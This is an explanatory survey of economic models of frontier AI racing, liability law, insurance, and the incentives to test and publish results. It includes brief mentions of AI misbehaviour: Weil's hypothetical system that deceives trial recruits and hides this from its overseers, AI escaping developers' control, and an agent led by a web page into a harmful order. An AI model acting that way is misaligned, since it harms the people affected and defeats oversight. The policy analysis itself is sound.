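In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Capabilities are safe below a threshold, which safety research raises at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm crosses the threshold, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end both their profits.

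In a simple numerical example, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 40 percent a year, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers it by 20 percent a year (both rates compound continuously). The safety threshold rises at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20 percent a year. If both pace, which means staying level with the threshold, their profits grow by 10 percent a year and there is no risk.

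If both firms pace, each grows 10 percentage points a year less than if both race, so both prefer pacing together if the hazard above the threshold is more than 10 percent a year. A firm that slows down alone loses 20 points, because its rival keeps advancing. The values below are multiples of a firm's current annual profit and assume a discount rate of 30 percent and a constant hazard above the threshold.

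| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 | Either racing or pacing |
| 25% | 5.0 | 2.9 | Pacing only |

Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and g the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. Pacing becomes an equilibrium when the hazard reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and always racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. Faster safety research favors pacing because racing then adds less growth.

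At a hazard of 25 percent, a firm that is ahead and level with the threshold would rather pace even if its rival always races. It gives up 20 points of growth to avoid a larger danger until the rival draws level. At 15 percent, the same firm would keep racing. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone if it expects the other to race regardless. Pacing can last if each firm expects the other to keep pacing, but to race forever once either firm races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people in a laboratory race based their choices on their rival's previous move and took more risks when they were behind.

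Firms already above the threshold may keep racing. At a hazard of 15 percent, two evenly matched firms pause only if safety research would catch up within about a year.

The lowest hazard in the table can lead to the highest chance of disaster. At 5 percent a year, the firms never slow down, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is 39 percent. At 25 percent, firms that start at the threshold stay there and face no risk. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model consider only their own profits, so the public could want them to slow down even when the hazard is far too low to make them do so.

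Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm deploys its internal progress after a fixed lag, and that the progress stays hidden and does not affect profit or risk until then. A firm can race unseen for the whole lag, and it keeps its lead even after its rival finds out and starts racing too. With the growth rates above and a hazard of 15 percent, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about three years. At 12 percent the limit is 13 months, and at 11 percent it is six months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag by tracking internal research.

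This reverses Armstrong and colleagues' result about information. Knowing that a rival is close behind is dangerous if a team can respond only by cutting its own safety. But if firms can respond to each other's moves, the same knowledge lets each of them hold back without fearing that a rival is secretly speeding up.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees that a high enough risk will slow a race. In Tan's model, the first to deploy takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe harms both players equally, whoever causes it. A player who expects the rival to deploy anyway faces that harm whether it deploys first or second. The harm therefore doesn't affect its choice, and players deploy even at an expected loss.

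Fudenberg and Koh differ from Tan on what restraint achieves. Their firms can expect restraint in return, while Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) studied the choice before a race begins and found that cooperation can be stable if the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The winner-takes-all prize is also an assumption, and *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers.

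Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that rivalry sometimes leads firms to deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, and sometimes leads them to wait too long so that they can learn from a rival's experiments.

### The prize for arriving early

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the race by adding rivals to the model behind the learn-then-replay policy. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their compute for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value, and arriving early improves a lab's odds. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are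 level.

If one of three rival labs arrives a month later, it loses 0.25 percent of its expected value because the payoff comes later and another 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize. The delay makes its own system safer, but that system accounts for only a third of the total hazard. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if all three labs waiting a month would cut the total hazard by at least 3 × 2.75, or 8.25, percentage points.

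Now suppose that a common rule binds all three. Nobody's chance of winning changes, and the delay makes all three systems safer, so a cut of 0.25 points is enough. With N labs, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, and a number κ for how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, the required cuts are

racing labs: N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

common rule: r

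The difference has two parts. One is the contest for the prize. The other is an externality, because two-thirds of the benefit of a lab's restraint goes to the other labs. Gan calculates what happens without each of them. (The 37 months below comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

| Who sets the pace | Compute for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
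| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing labs that count all the danger they add | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Separate labs, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Research continues even at a 0.06 percent share of compute, because compute doubles every six months in the model. By month 69, that share is larger than all the compute the lab had at the start.

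The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first achieves 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the reduction. Removing it second, when the labs already count all the danger they add, achieves only 39 percent. The average across the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the contest and the labs' disregard for danger multiply each other's effects, since a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger also gives three times as much weight to the prize.

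The 18 months and the 75 percent are again inputs from the AI Futures Project. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that labs devote half of their compute to capability research. The model therefore calculates how strong the contest must be to explain the assumed speed, and how slowly the labs would go if a rule bound them all, but it doesn't predict how fast labs will race. The common rule maximizes only the labs' joint value. It leaves out the benefits to customers, which could favor a faster pace, and everyone else's losses in a catastrophe, which could favor a slower one.

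### More rivals

In Gan's model, two labs take 28 months and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four labs put as much compute as they can into capability research, finish in under 15 months and face an 81 percent chance. For these figures, Gan assumes that the industry's danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

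Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. A firm that drops out would still suffer any catastrophe a rival caused, so it might as well try to win.

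The number of firms also affects whether limits on compute help. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. In an account of the work by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have room for both safety and new capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits, and a policy of fewer, better-funded firms is open to that objection.

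### One careful lab and a rule for all

If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06 percent on its own, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. With a milder cut to 10 percent, one lab acting alone lowers the risk to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three make the cut. The lone lab then achieves 30 percent of the full reduction, only a slightly larger fraction than with the stricter cut.

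When one lab slows down, the size of the prize determines whether its rivals slow down or speed up. With three nearly level labs, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab is worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. In Gan's example, the prize is worth exactly three times as much. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris, they find that rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to more safety and a slower pace. Either way, the commitment must be hard to undo, since each lab would gain by speeding up again.

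A firm that can't safely slow down alone may therefore want a rule that slows everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see this as one reason AI companies might call for regulation while investing billions in development. The rule needs enforcement, because a lab still improves its odds by secretly breaking it. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to do less research can look like a cartel. Gan argues that regulators should distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output.

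In this model, rules about safety work don't replace a limit on speed. If every lab must devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5, racing labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share under a common rule, it would be 4.1 percent. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, would not slow the race.

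### Publishing every finding

Gan also finds, surprisingly, that labs would slow to the common rule's pace if each published its capability findings immediately. All the labs would then work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also make every lab's system more dangerous, so a lab could no longer gain time for itself while its rivals carried most of the added risk.

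The result depends on labs publishing all their findings immediately. If a lab could keep its findings to itself for three months, its chance of winning under Gan's contest formula would rise from 33 to 38.5 percent, and part of the reason to race would return. Labs could also keep some research private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would see the published findings.

The danger in the model is that AI escapes its developers' control. Publishing findings might increase a different danger, that outsiders use them to cause harm. Gan's argument that labs race because they can keep a lead is more convincing than Gan's case for releasing everything.

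### Rival countries

A rule that binds all of one country's labs leaves foreign labs free to continue. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival country that is six months behind and at first gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the rival has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

One country acting alone cannot take the 69-month path, because the follower would overtake it after about 14 months. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe in either country is 80 percent. The slowest steady pace that keeps the leader ahead until it finishes lowers that chance to 72 percent. The best steady pace, somewhat faster, lowers it to 57 percent.

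Some domestic limits raise worldwide risk. One ceiling on monthly risk cuts the risk from the leader's own labs from 75 to 65 percent but raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader late in development, when the systems are most dangerous, and gives a follower with much less safety knowledge time to catch up. Open publication would also help the follower by spreading ideas faster.

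If both countries pause for a year and continue their safety research, the worldwide risk falls to 27 percent. A two-year pause lowers it to 7 percent if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the risk after the same pause is 79 percent, almost the same as in a race.

Each country would still be tempted to cheat. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the result is an open race. Cheating offers no expected gain once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent. Cooperation gives each country 1.5 over an open race, so neither would pay more than that for inspections.

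Because compute keeps growing during the pause, a secret project that starts later catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months after two years. Inspections must become more intensive to detect the project in time, and from month 19 they cost more than cooperation is worth. The agreement could last until month 32 if inspections cost half as much, and could never begin if they cost twice as much. Verified safety research by both sides would make cooperation more valuable and extend the agreement from month 19 to about month 25.

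Agreements are harder to reach when the developers are nearly equal. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original inspection cost. *IAEA Solution* (2022) models a different bargain, in which the leader shares some of its technology in return for restraint. This bargain also depends on the gap between the developers, which in some cases must be neither too small nor too large.

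### Which results depend on the numbers

In more than one model, competing developers often go faster or take less care than they would if they could decide together, and adding competitors usually increases the danger. Armstrong and colleagues' exception for skilled teams and Choi and colleagues' waiting firms show that neither result always holds. The effect of information depends on whether developers can respond to what they learn.

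Gan's percentages are much less secure, because they depend on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if done first and 20 percent if done second, for an average of 44 percent, so the externality becomes the larger cause. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, labs would devote more than half of their compute to capability research even without a contest. AI researchers' median estimates of 5 to 10 percent are in that range, although Gan points out that the risk if labs race at full speed should be higher than these overall estimates.

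The length of the race matters less. When Gan holds the strength of the contest fixed and varies the full-speed period from 9 to 36 months, removing the contest first still closes about 91 percent of the gap.

The agreement between countries is the most fragile result. Gan's payoffs are illustrative, and no evidence guided the values that countries are assumed to place on survival and control. When Gan instead uses the catastrophe risks from the model's own scenario, an open race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. The threat to restart therefore does not deter cheating until month 6, and cooperation can last only from then until month 10. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that it lasts about three days.

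## Models of liability, insurance and spending on safety

Liability law makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so it could restrain a careless developer without a regulator having to set the industry's pace. A company that expects to pay for harm will spend on safety until another dollar of spending saves it only a dollar in expected payments. If it has to pay for all the harm, it will spend the amount society would want it to spend.

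Let x be the company's spending on safety, p(x) the chance of a disaster after that spending, H the harm and A the company's assets. Society wants the lowest possible value of x + p(x) × H. But the company has limited liability, which means it cannot pay for more harm than its assets are worth, so it minimizes

x + p(x) × (H or A, whichever is smaller)

The company from the opening example expects a $10 billion profit from a system with a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. Suppose that spending x billion dollars on safety lowers that chance to 1 percent divided by (1 + x), so the first billion halves it.

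| Most the company can pay | Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Expected result for the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | None | 1% | −$10 billion |
| $400 billion | $1 billion | 0.5% | −$1 billion |
| $2 trillion | $3.5 billion | 0.22% | +$2.1 billion |

With $100 billion of assets, the company expects to pay $1 billion if it does no safety work. The first dollar spent on safety would save it only a dollar, and each later dollar would save less, so it spends nothing. A company that could pay for the whole disaster would spend $3.5 billion on safety, and releasing the system would then be good for the world.

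The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability suits AI better than a tax would. A carbon tax works because economists can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular ton. Weil expects that with AI, people could often trace the harm to a system and its developer, even though nobody knows how much risk a given decision adds.

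Weil favors strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, victims must show that the company took less than reasonable care, so a company that follows standard practice has little to gain from inventing something safer.

Critics usually object that strict liability discourages useful inventions. Suppose the example company could do nothing to lower the 1 percent risk, but its system would bring other people $15 billion of benefits that the company could not charge for. The world would gain $25 billion and lose $20 billion on average, but a fully liable company would not release the system, because it would gain only $10 billion itself and pay an average of $20 billion for harm. Weil proposes subsidizing the benefits directly, since excusing companies from paying for harm rewards dangerous systems as much as useful ones.

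### Testing, approval and liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares liability with mandatory testing and regulatory approval. In its model, revised in January 2024, a single developer chooses how novel a system to build, whether to try it on a small group first, and whether to release it. Users value novelty, but a more novel system has more uncertain side effects. The developer receives the system's full value to users but suffers only one person's share of the harm to the public.

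Approval alone fails because it doesn't control what the developer builds. Suppose a cautious design is worth 10 to users and causes 1 in harm to the public, while a bold design is worth 14 and causes 8 in harm. A regulator who approves any system that does more good than harm would approve both. Society would gain 9 from the cautious design and 6 from the bold one, but the developer earns more from the bold one, so it builds that one. Mandatory testing alone also fails, because a developer that learns about the harm can still release the system.

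Full liability solves both problems by making the developer's profit equal to society's gain. Suppose instead that liability is limited, so the developer never pays more in a period than it earns in that period. A system earns 10 in each of two periods and has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it does 200 of damage in each period of full use. If the developer releases the system at once, it expects to earn 10 and pay 1 in the first period, so it skips the test even though society expects a net loss of 10 in that period.

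The outcome is better in the second period because everyone knows whether the system is harmful, and the developer withdraws a harmful one since damages would take all its revenue. Mandatory testing fixes the first-period problem by replacing the full release with a small trial. In the model, combining testing with capped liability therefore gives the best outcome whenever a test is worthwhile, and the developer also chooses the right level of novelty.

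Mandatory testing also delays the release of safe systems. If the chance of harm were only 2 percent, immediate release would be worth 6 to society in the first period, and society would lose that by waiting for the test. Guerreiro and colleagues consider this a small loss because testing usually takes up little of a system's life. But they also assume that a tiny trial reveals all the harm, which would not be true of harms that appear only once a system is in wide use.

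In a new version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) now conclude that mandatory testing followed by approval achieves the best outcome without liability, and that liability does not achieve it even if developers can pay for all the damage they cause.

Full liability may not prevent harmful releases, mainly because developers may be more optimistic than regulators. Suppose a developer expects to earn 10 from a system that could cause 200 of damage. The developer thinks the chance of that damage is 2 percent, while the regulator thinks it is 10 percent. Under full liability, the developer expects to pay 4 in damages, so it releases the system, although the regulator expects 20 of harm. A tax charged in advance could correct for this optimism only if the regulator knew what each developer believed, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A limit on the number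 of users in a trial works whatever the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary trial of this kind.

Approval does better in the new version partly because the developer has already designed its system. The model no longer includes the choice between a cautious and a bold design, so it doesn't show that approval would lead companies to build safer systems. It also evaluates every outcome using the regulator's beliefs, but developers' optimism may be justified if they know more about the risks than regulators do. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when disagreement is small and courts can enforce damages.

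If an AI system harms its own users, those who foresee the harm will pay less for the system, which gives the developer a reason to reduce the harm. If users don't foresee it, perhaps because the system exploits their lack of self-control, the developer can charge the full price, and its interests diverge further from society's.

### Providers and the firms that use their models

Many people use AI through a company that has bought access to another company's model. A travel agency's chatbot, for example, might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Either the agency or the model's provider could have paid for the training that would have prevented this.

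*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider and several competing client firms, where only the firms pay for accidents. The provider first pays for safety training. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee, adds its own safety training, and competes for customers.

Each firm wants a total of k units of safety data and collects whatever the provider has not supplied. If the provider collects n units, they are worth n^ρ units to each firm, where ρ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the provider's data suits the firms' tasks better.

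The provider may invest too little in training because it pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. It bargains over fees after it has spent the money, and it gets a share φ of what access to the model is worth to each firm. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more training, but each bargains separately.

If m firms pay flat subscriptions, data costs everyone the same and the firms still add some of their own, the provider collects

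n = (m × φ × ρ)^(1/(1 − ρ))

The best amount for the industry is the same expression without φ. With ten firms and both φ and ρ equal to one half, the provider collects 6.25 units, but 25 would be best for the industry. If each firm wants a total of 6 units, the firms make up the difference and their products are just as safe as they would be with 25. But the industry pays for 40.25 units instead of 34, counting the model's first unit as free. The shortfall makes products less safe only if the provider supplies so much that the firms add nothing.

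Competition can have the opposite effect, because a firm with a safer product takes customers from its rivals. In one case of Tsoy's model, ten firms sell fairly similar products, and each wants twice as much safety data as would maximize their joint profit.

This version of the model assumes that the provider and each firm bargain over the firm's safety spending as well as the fee. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it, and safety spending and profits stay the same. Adding new liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the harm. If it can't, the extra cost mainly shrinks the business and may reduce safety spending.

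In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never makes products less safe, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that a weak standard can make products less safe. Their model has a creator of a general-purpose system and a specialist who adapts it. The two agree on how to split the revenue, then the creator invests in safety, and then the specialist adds more. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

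The table shows what happens if they split the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety standard | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the creator, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A standard of 0.49 for the specialist lowers the final system's safety, even though the system was already safer than that. The creator knows that the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway, so the creator stops investing in safety. With these numbers, any standard for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the standard itself, a fall of almost a quarter at worst. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard lowers safety however the companies split the revenue, as long as both get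 some.

Standards that apply to both companies can double safety and raise each company's profit. Each would gain if both invested more in safety, but neither can trust the other to do so without a rule. They may therefore want regulation, just as rival developers in a race might.

The two models disagree because the specialist and the firms respond differently when the creator or provider cuts back on safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the creator does, so a creator that cuts back loses revenue. A standard prevents this loss by forcing the specialist to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, the firms make up the shortfall even without regulation, so a standard below their target changes nothing.

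The timing of the bargain also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree how to divide the revenue before anyone invests, so the creator keeps its full share even if it leaves the work to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the provider bargains after investing and gets lower fees if it has left the firms more to do. Tsoy's model therefore seems closer to a provider selling access to a finished AI system, and Laufer and colleagues' to a partnership with a revenue share fixed in advance.

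A regulator unsure which model applies could set standards for both companies, since this can work in either model. But neither model is a good guide to catastrophes. Tsoy excludes them, and Laufer and colleagues assume that customers pay more for a safer product, which customers have less reason to do when the danger is mostly to other people.

### Catastrophes too large to pay for

Weil's main proposal is to make companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

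Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a drug trial, recruits people by deceit and hides this from its overseers. The drug harms 100 participants, who are each owed $100,000. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million. The paper also discusses putting part of such damages into an AI safety fund.

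These damages are too low unless every deployment with that risk leads to such a case. If only one in ten does, the company expects to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk, and the court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference. If only one in a hundred does, the award would have to be $200 billion, twice the assets of the company in the opening example. The method therefore works only if near misses are fairly common.

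Weil acknowledges that liability works poorly if near misses are unlikely. Companies might also learn to prevent small, visible failures without making a catastrophe less likely. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger and suggests basing punitive damages largely on how closely the small harm is tied to the catastrophic risk.

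The law is another obstacle. American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and are reluctant to award many times the victim's loss. In the drug trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the loss. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. An insurer would charge for the risk before deployment, so the price would no longer depend on an optimistic developer's estimate. In the opening example, full cover would cost $20 billion at a fair price, and the company would not release the system. If it first spent $3.5 billion on safety, the premium would fall to about $4.5 billion and release would be profitable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that such insurance can regulate only what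 liability law covers.

This works only if insurers can tell a safer system from a more dangerous one. If an insurer charges the same premium at a 1 percent risk as at 0.22 percent, the developer gains nothing from its safety spending. An insurer relying on experience alone would need to see more than 1,300 similar releases without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that the risk was no higher than 0.22 percent, and AI systems change long before that. An insurer also has limited assets, so it may disregard part of a $2 trillion loss just as the developer does.

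Weil answers a similar objection to punitive damages by arguing that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. This argument supports compulsory insurance less well, because an insurer has to set its price before anything goes wrong.

The government could cover the losses that insurers can't. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of American nuclear power companies, required them to insure up to the cap, and left the public to bear any losses above it. Weil opposes copying it for AI because a cap removes companies' reason to prevent the largest disasters. With a $100 billion cap, the example company would again spend nothing on safety, though its victims would be more likely to be compensated. Weil adds that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but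 nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. The government could restore the incentive for safety by charging companies for its cover according to their risk, but it would have the same trouble pricing that risk as insurers do.

Some harms fall outside liability. If one laboratory publishes findings that lead a rival to hurry and release a dangerous system, Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold the first laboratory responsible. Weil also places political disinformation outside liability, and notes that developers could move to countries with weaker rules. Liability would not remove the prize for arriving first, which drives much of the race in Gan's model.

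### Liability and insurance in 2026

The United States and the European Union rely on different parts of these models. Guerreiro and colleagues write that the United States mostly applies existing liability law, consumer protection and sector-specific rules after harm has occurred. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses in advance and provides for supervised trials of others. Weil's version of liability remains a proposal. In February 2026, Harvard College advertised a talk in which Weil would again argue for strict liability, insurance that scales with capability, and punitive damages.

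AI agents make it harder to decide who should pay for harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that places a harmful order for a company. The cause might be a combination of a supplier's web page, the software that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the permission that let the agent place orders, and the review process that let it repeat the mistake. A court can divide the damages only if a record connects each decision to the action that followed.

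Major insurers have been trying to exclude AI liabilities from the policies they sell to companies. Guerreiro and colleagues link this to uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. Where insurers succeed, victims can recover no more than the company itself can pay.

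## Models of the incentive to test and to publish results

Courts, insurers and regulators can respond to a danger only if somebody has looked for it, which usually means paying for a test. Economists use the term "value of information" for how much, on average, a test improves the decision that follows.

Suppose society gains 10 if a released system is safe and loses 50 if it is not, and the chance that it is unsafe is 10 percent. Releasing it untested is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. With a perfect test, the developer releases only safe systems, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The test is therefore worth 5 to society.

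Now suppose that the developer receives the whole gain but bears only a fifth of the harm, so it loses 10 if the system is dangerous. Untested release is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the developer, and tested release is worth 9. The test is worth only 1 to the developer, so the developer would not pay 3 for it, even though testing would leave society better off.

The table shows what a perfect test is worth at other chances of harm.

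| Chance of harm | Value to society | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 |
| 17% | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 7 | 3 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |

When the chance of harm is above 17 percent, society would rather not release an untested system, but the developer would still release one until the chance reached 50 percent. The test is worth the same to both only when the chance of harm is at least 50 percent.

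Real tests also fail some safe systems. A test that catches 80 percent of dangerous systems and fails 10 percent of safe ones is worth 3.1 to society but nothing to the developer, who would release a system even if it failed. A system that fails still has a 53 percent chance of being safe, so the developer expects to gain 0.6 from releasing it, while society expects to lose 18.

### Methods that everyone can copy

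A developer has even less reason to invent a test than to run one, because test methods are often public goods. If ten developers faced the decision above, a perfect method that worked for all of them would be worth 50 to society but only 1 to the developer that paid for it.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists reputation, regulation and the chance to make products more useful as reasons for companies to do safety research. Of 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, 39 percent were about learning from human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful. Another 11 percent were about safety evaluations. Delaney and colleagues expected some neglected areas, such as the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, to progress slowly without money from governments,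 philanthropists or universities. The count of papers leaves out unpublished work, so it may understate what companies do.

Public funding could pay for test methods, but sharing a test can make it less reliable. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which concerns tests of how easily users can get around a model's safeguards, notes that the more prompts and methods are public, the harder it is to show that a model was not trained on them. It recommends publishing overall results and giving detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers.

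### Why silence does not always give a developer away

Buyers might be able to get developers to publish test results by distrusting any developer that publishes none. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that this kind of distrust can force sellers to disclose nearly everything they know, a process called unraveling.

Suppose five developers sell systems that are each worth 10 to a buyer before any harm. The systems do 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 of harm to the buyer, and each developer knows only its own figure. If none of them publishes, buyers expect a harm of 4 and pay 6. The two safest developers publish because they can then charge more. The average harm among the other three is 6, so the developer whose system does 4 of harm publishes too. The average for the last two is 7, so the developer whose system does 6 of harm also publishes. Buyers can then infer that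 the remaining system does 8 of harm, and they pay 2 for it.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list the assumptions behind this result, including that sellers know how good their products are, that publishing costs nothing, and that buyers notice when a seller publishes nothing and draw the right conclusion. Restaurants, for example, have usually shown customers their hygiene reports only once a law required it. Cigarette makers did not reveal the long-term harm of smoking, even if their own brand was less harmful, because the news would have reduced demand for every brand. A developer with a fairly safe AI system might likewise keep quiet about dangers that its rivals' systems share.

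Unraveling also stops if buyers cannot tell who has tested, as Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Suppose there are five more developers that have never tested their systems, which do an average harm of 4. The tested developers with harms of 0, 2 and 4 publish, but those with harms of 6 and 8 stay silent because buyers cannot distinguish them from the untested developers. The average harm of the seven systems without published results is (5 × 4 + 6 + 8) / 7, or 4.9, so buyers treat the most dangerous system as if its harm were 4.9 instead of 8. The untested developers lose a little because buyers think their systems are worse than they are. They would like to prove that they are not withholding bad results, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor can certify this. A government has a better chance of verifying it, because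 it can demand documents and testimony under oath.

Getting more developers to take a test, even a crude one, would leave less information hidden. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) finds that a certifier maximizing its own profit designs a test that only some sellers take, so some results stay hidden. A regulator that wanted buyers to know as much as possible would choose a less precise test that more sellers take.

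This reasoning assumes that buyers fear for their own safety. If an AI system mainly endangers bystanders, buyers have little reason to pay less when its developer doesn't publish test results, and unraveling may never begin.

### When a duty to publish discourages testing

The government could simply require developers to publish whatever they find. But Polinsky and Shavell show that this gives developers less reason to look.

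In the example above, a developer that is allowed to hide bad results earns 10, 8 or 6 after a good result and 5.1 after a bad one, for an average of 6.9. An untested developer earns 5.1, so the test is worth 1.7. If developers must publish every result, a tested developer earns 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2, for an average of 6. An untested developer also earns 6, because buyers now know that it has no result to hide, so the test is worth nothing to the developer.

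In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, buyers differ in how much they value the product. A test then has some value to a firm that must publish the result, but always less than if publication were voluntary. If demand falls linearly with price, a test whose result must be published is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society.

Either mandatory or voluntary publication can be better overall, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple way to tell which. Voluntary publication leads to more tests and so gives buyers more good news, but the bad news stays hidden. The extra good news is less useful if the main purpose of testing is to find the rare system that could cause a disaster.

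A government that could fully control how much firms test should also require them to publish the results. But actual testing rules are narrow. American bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

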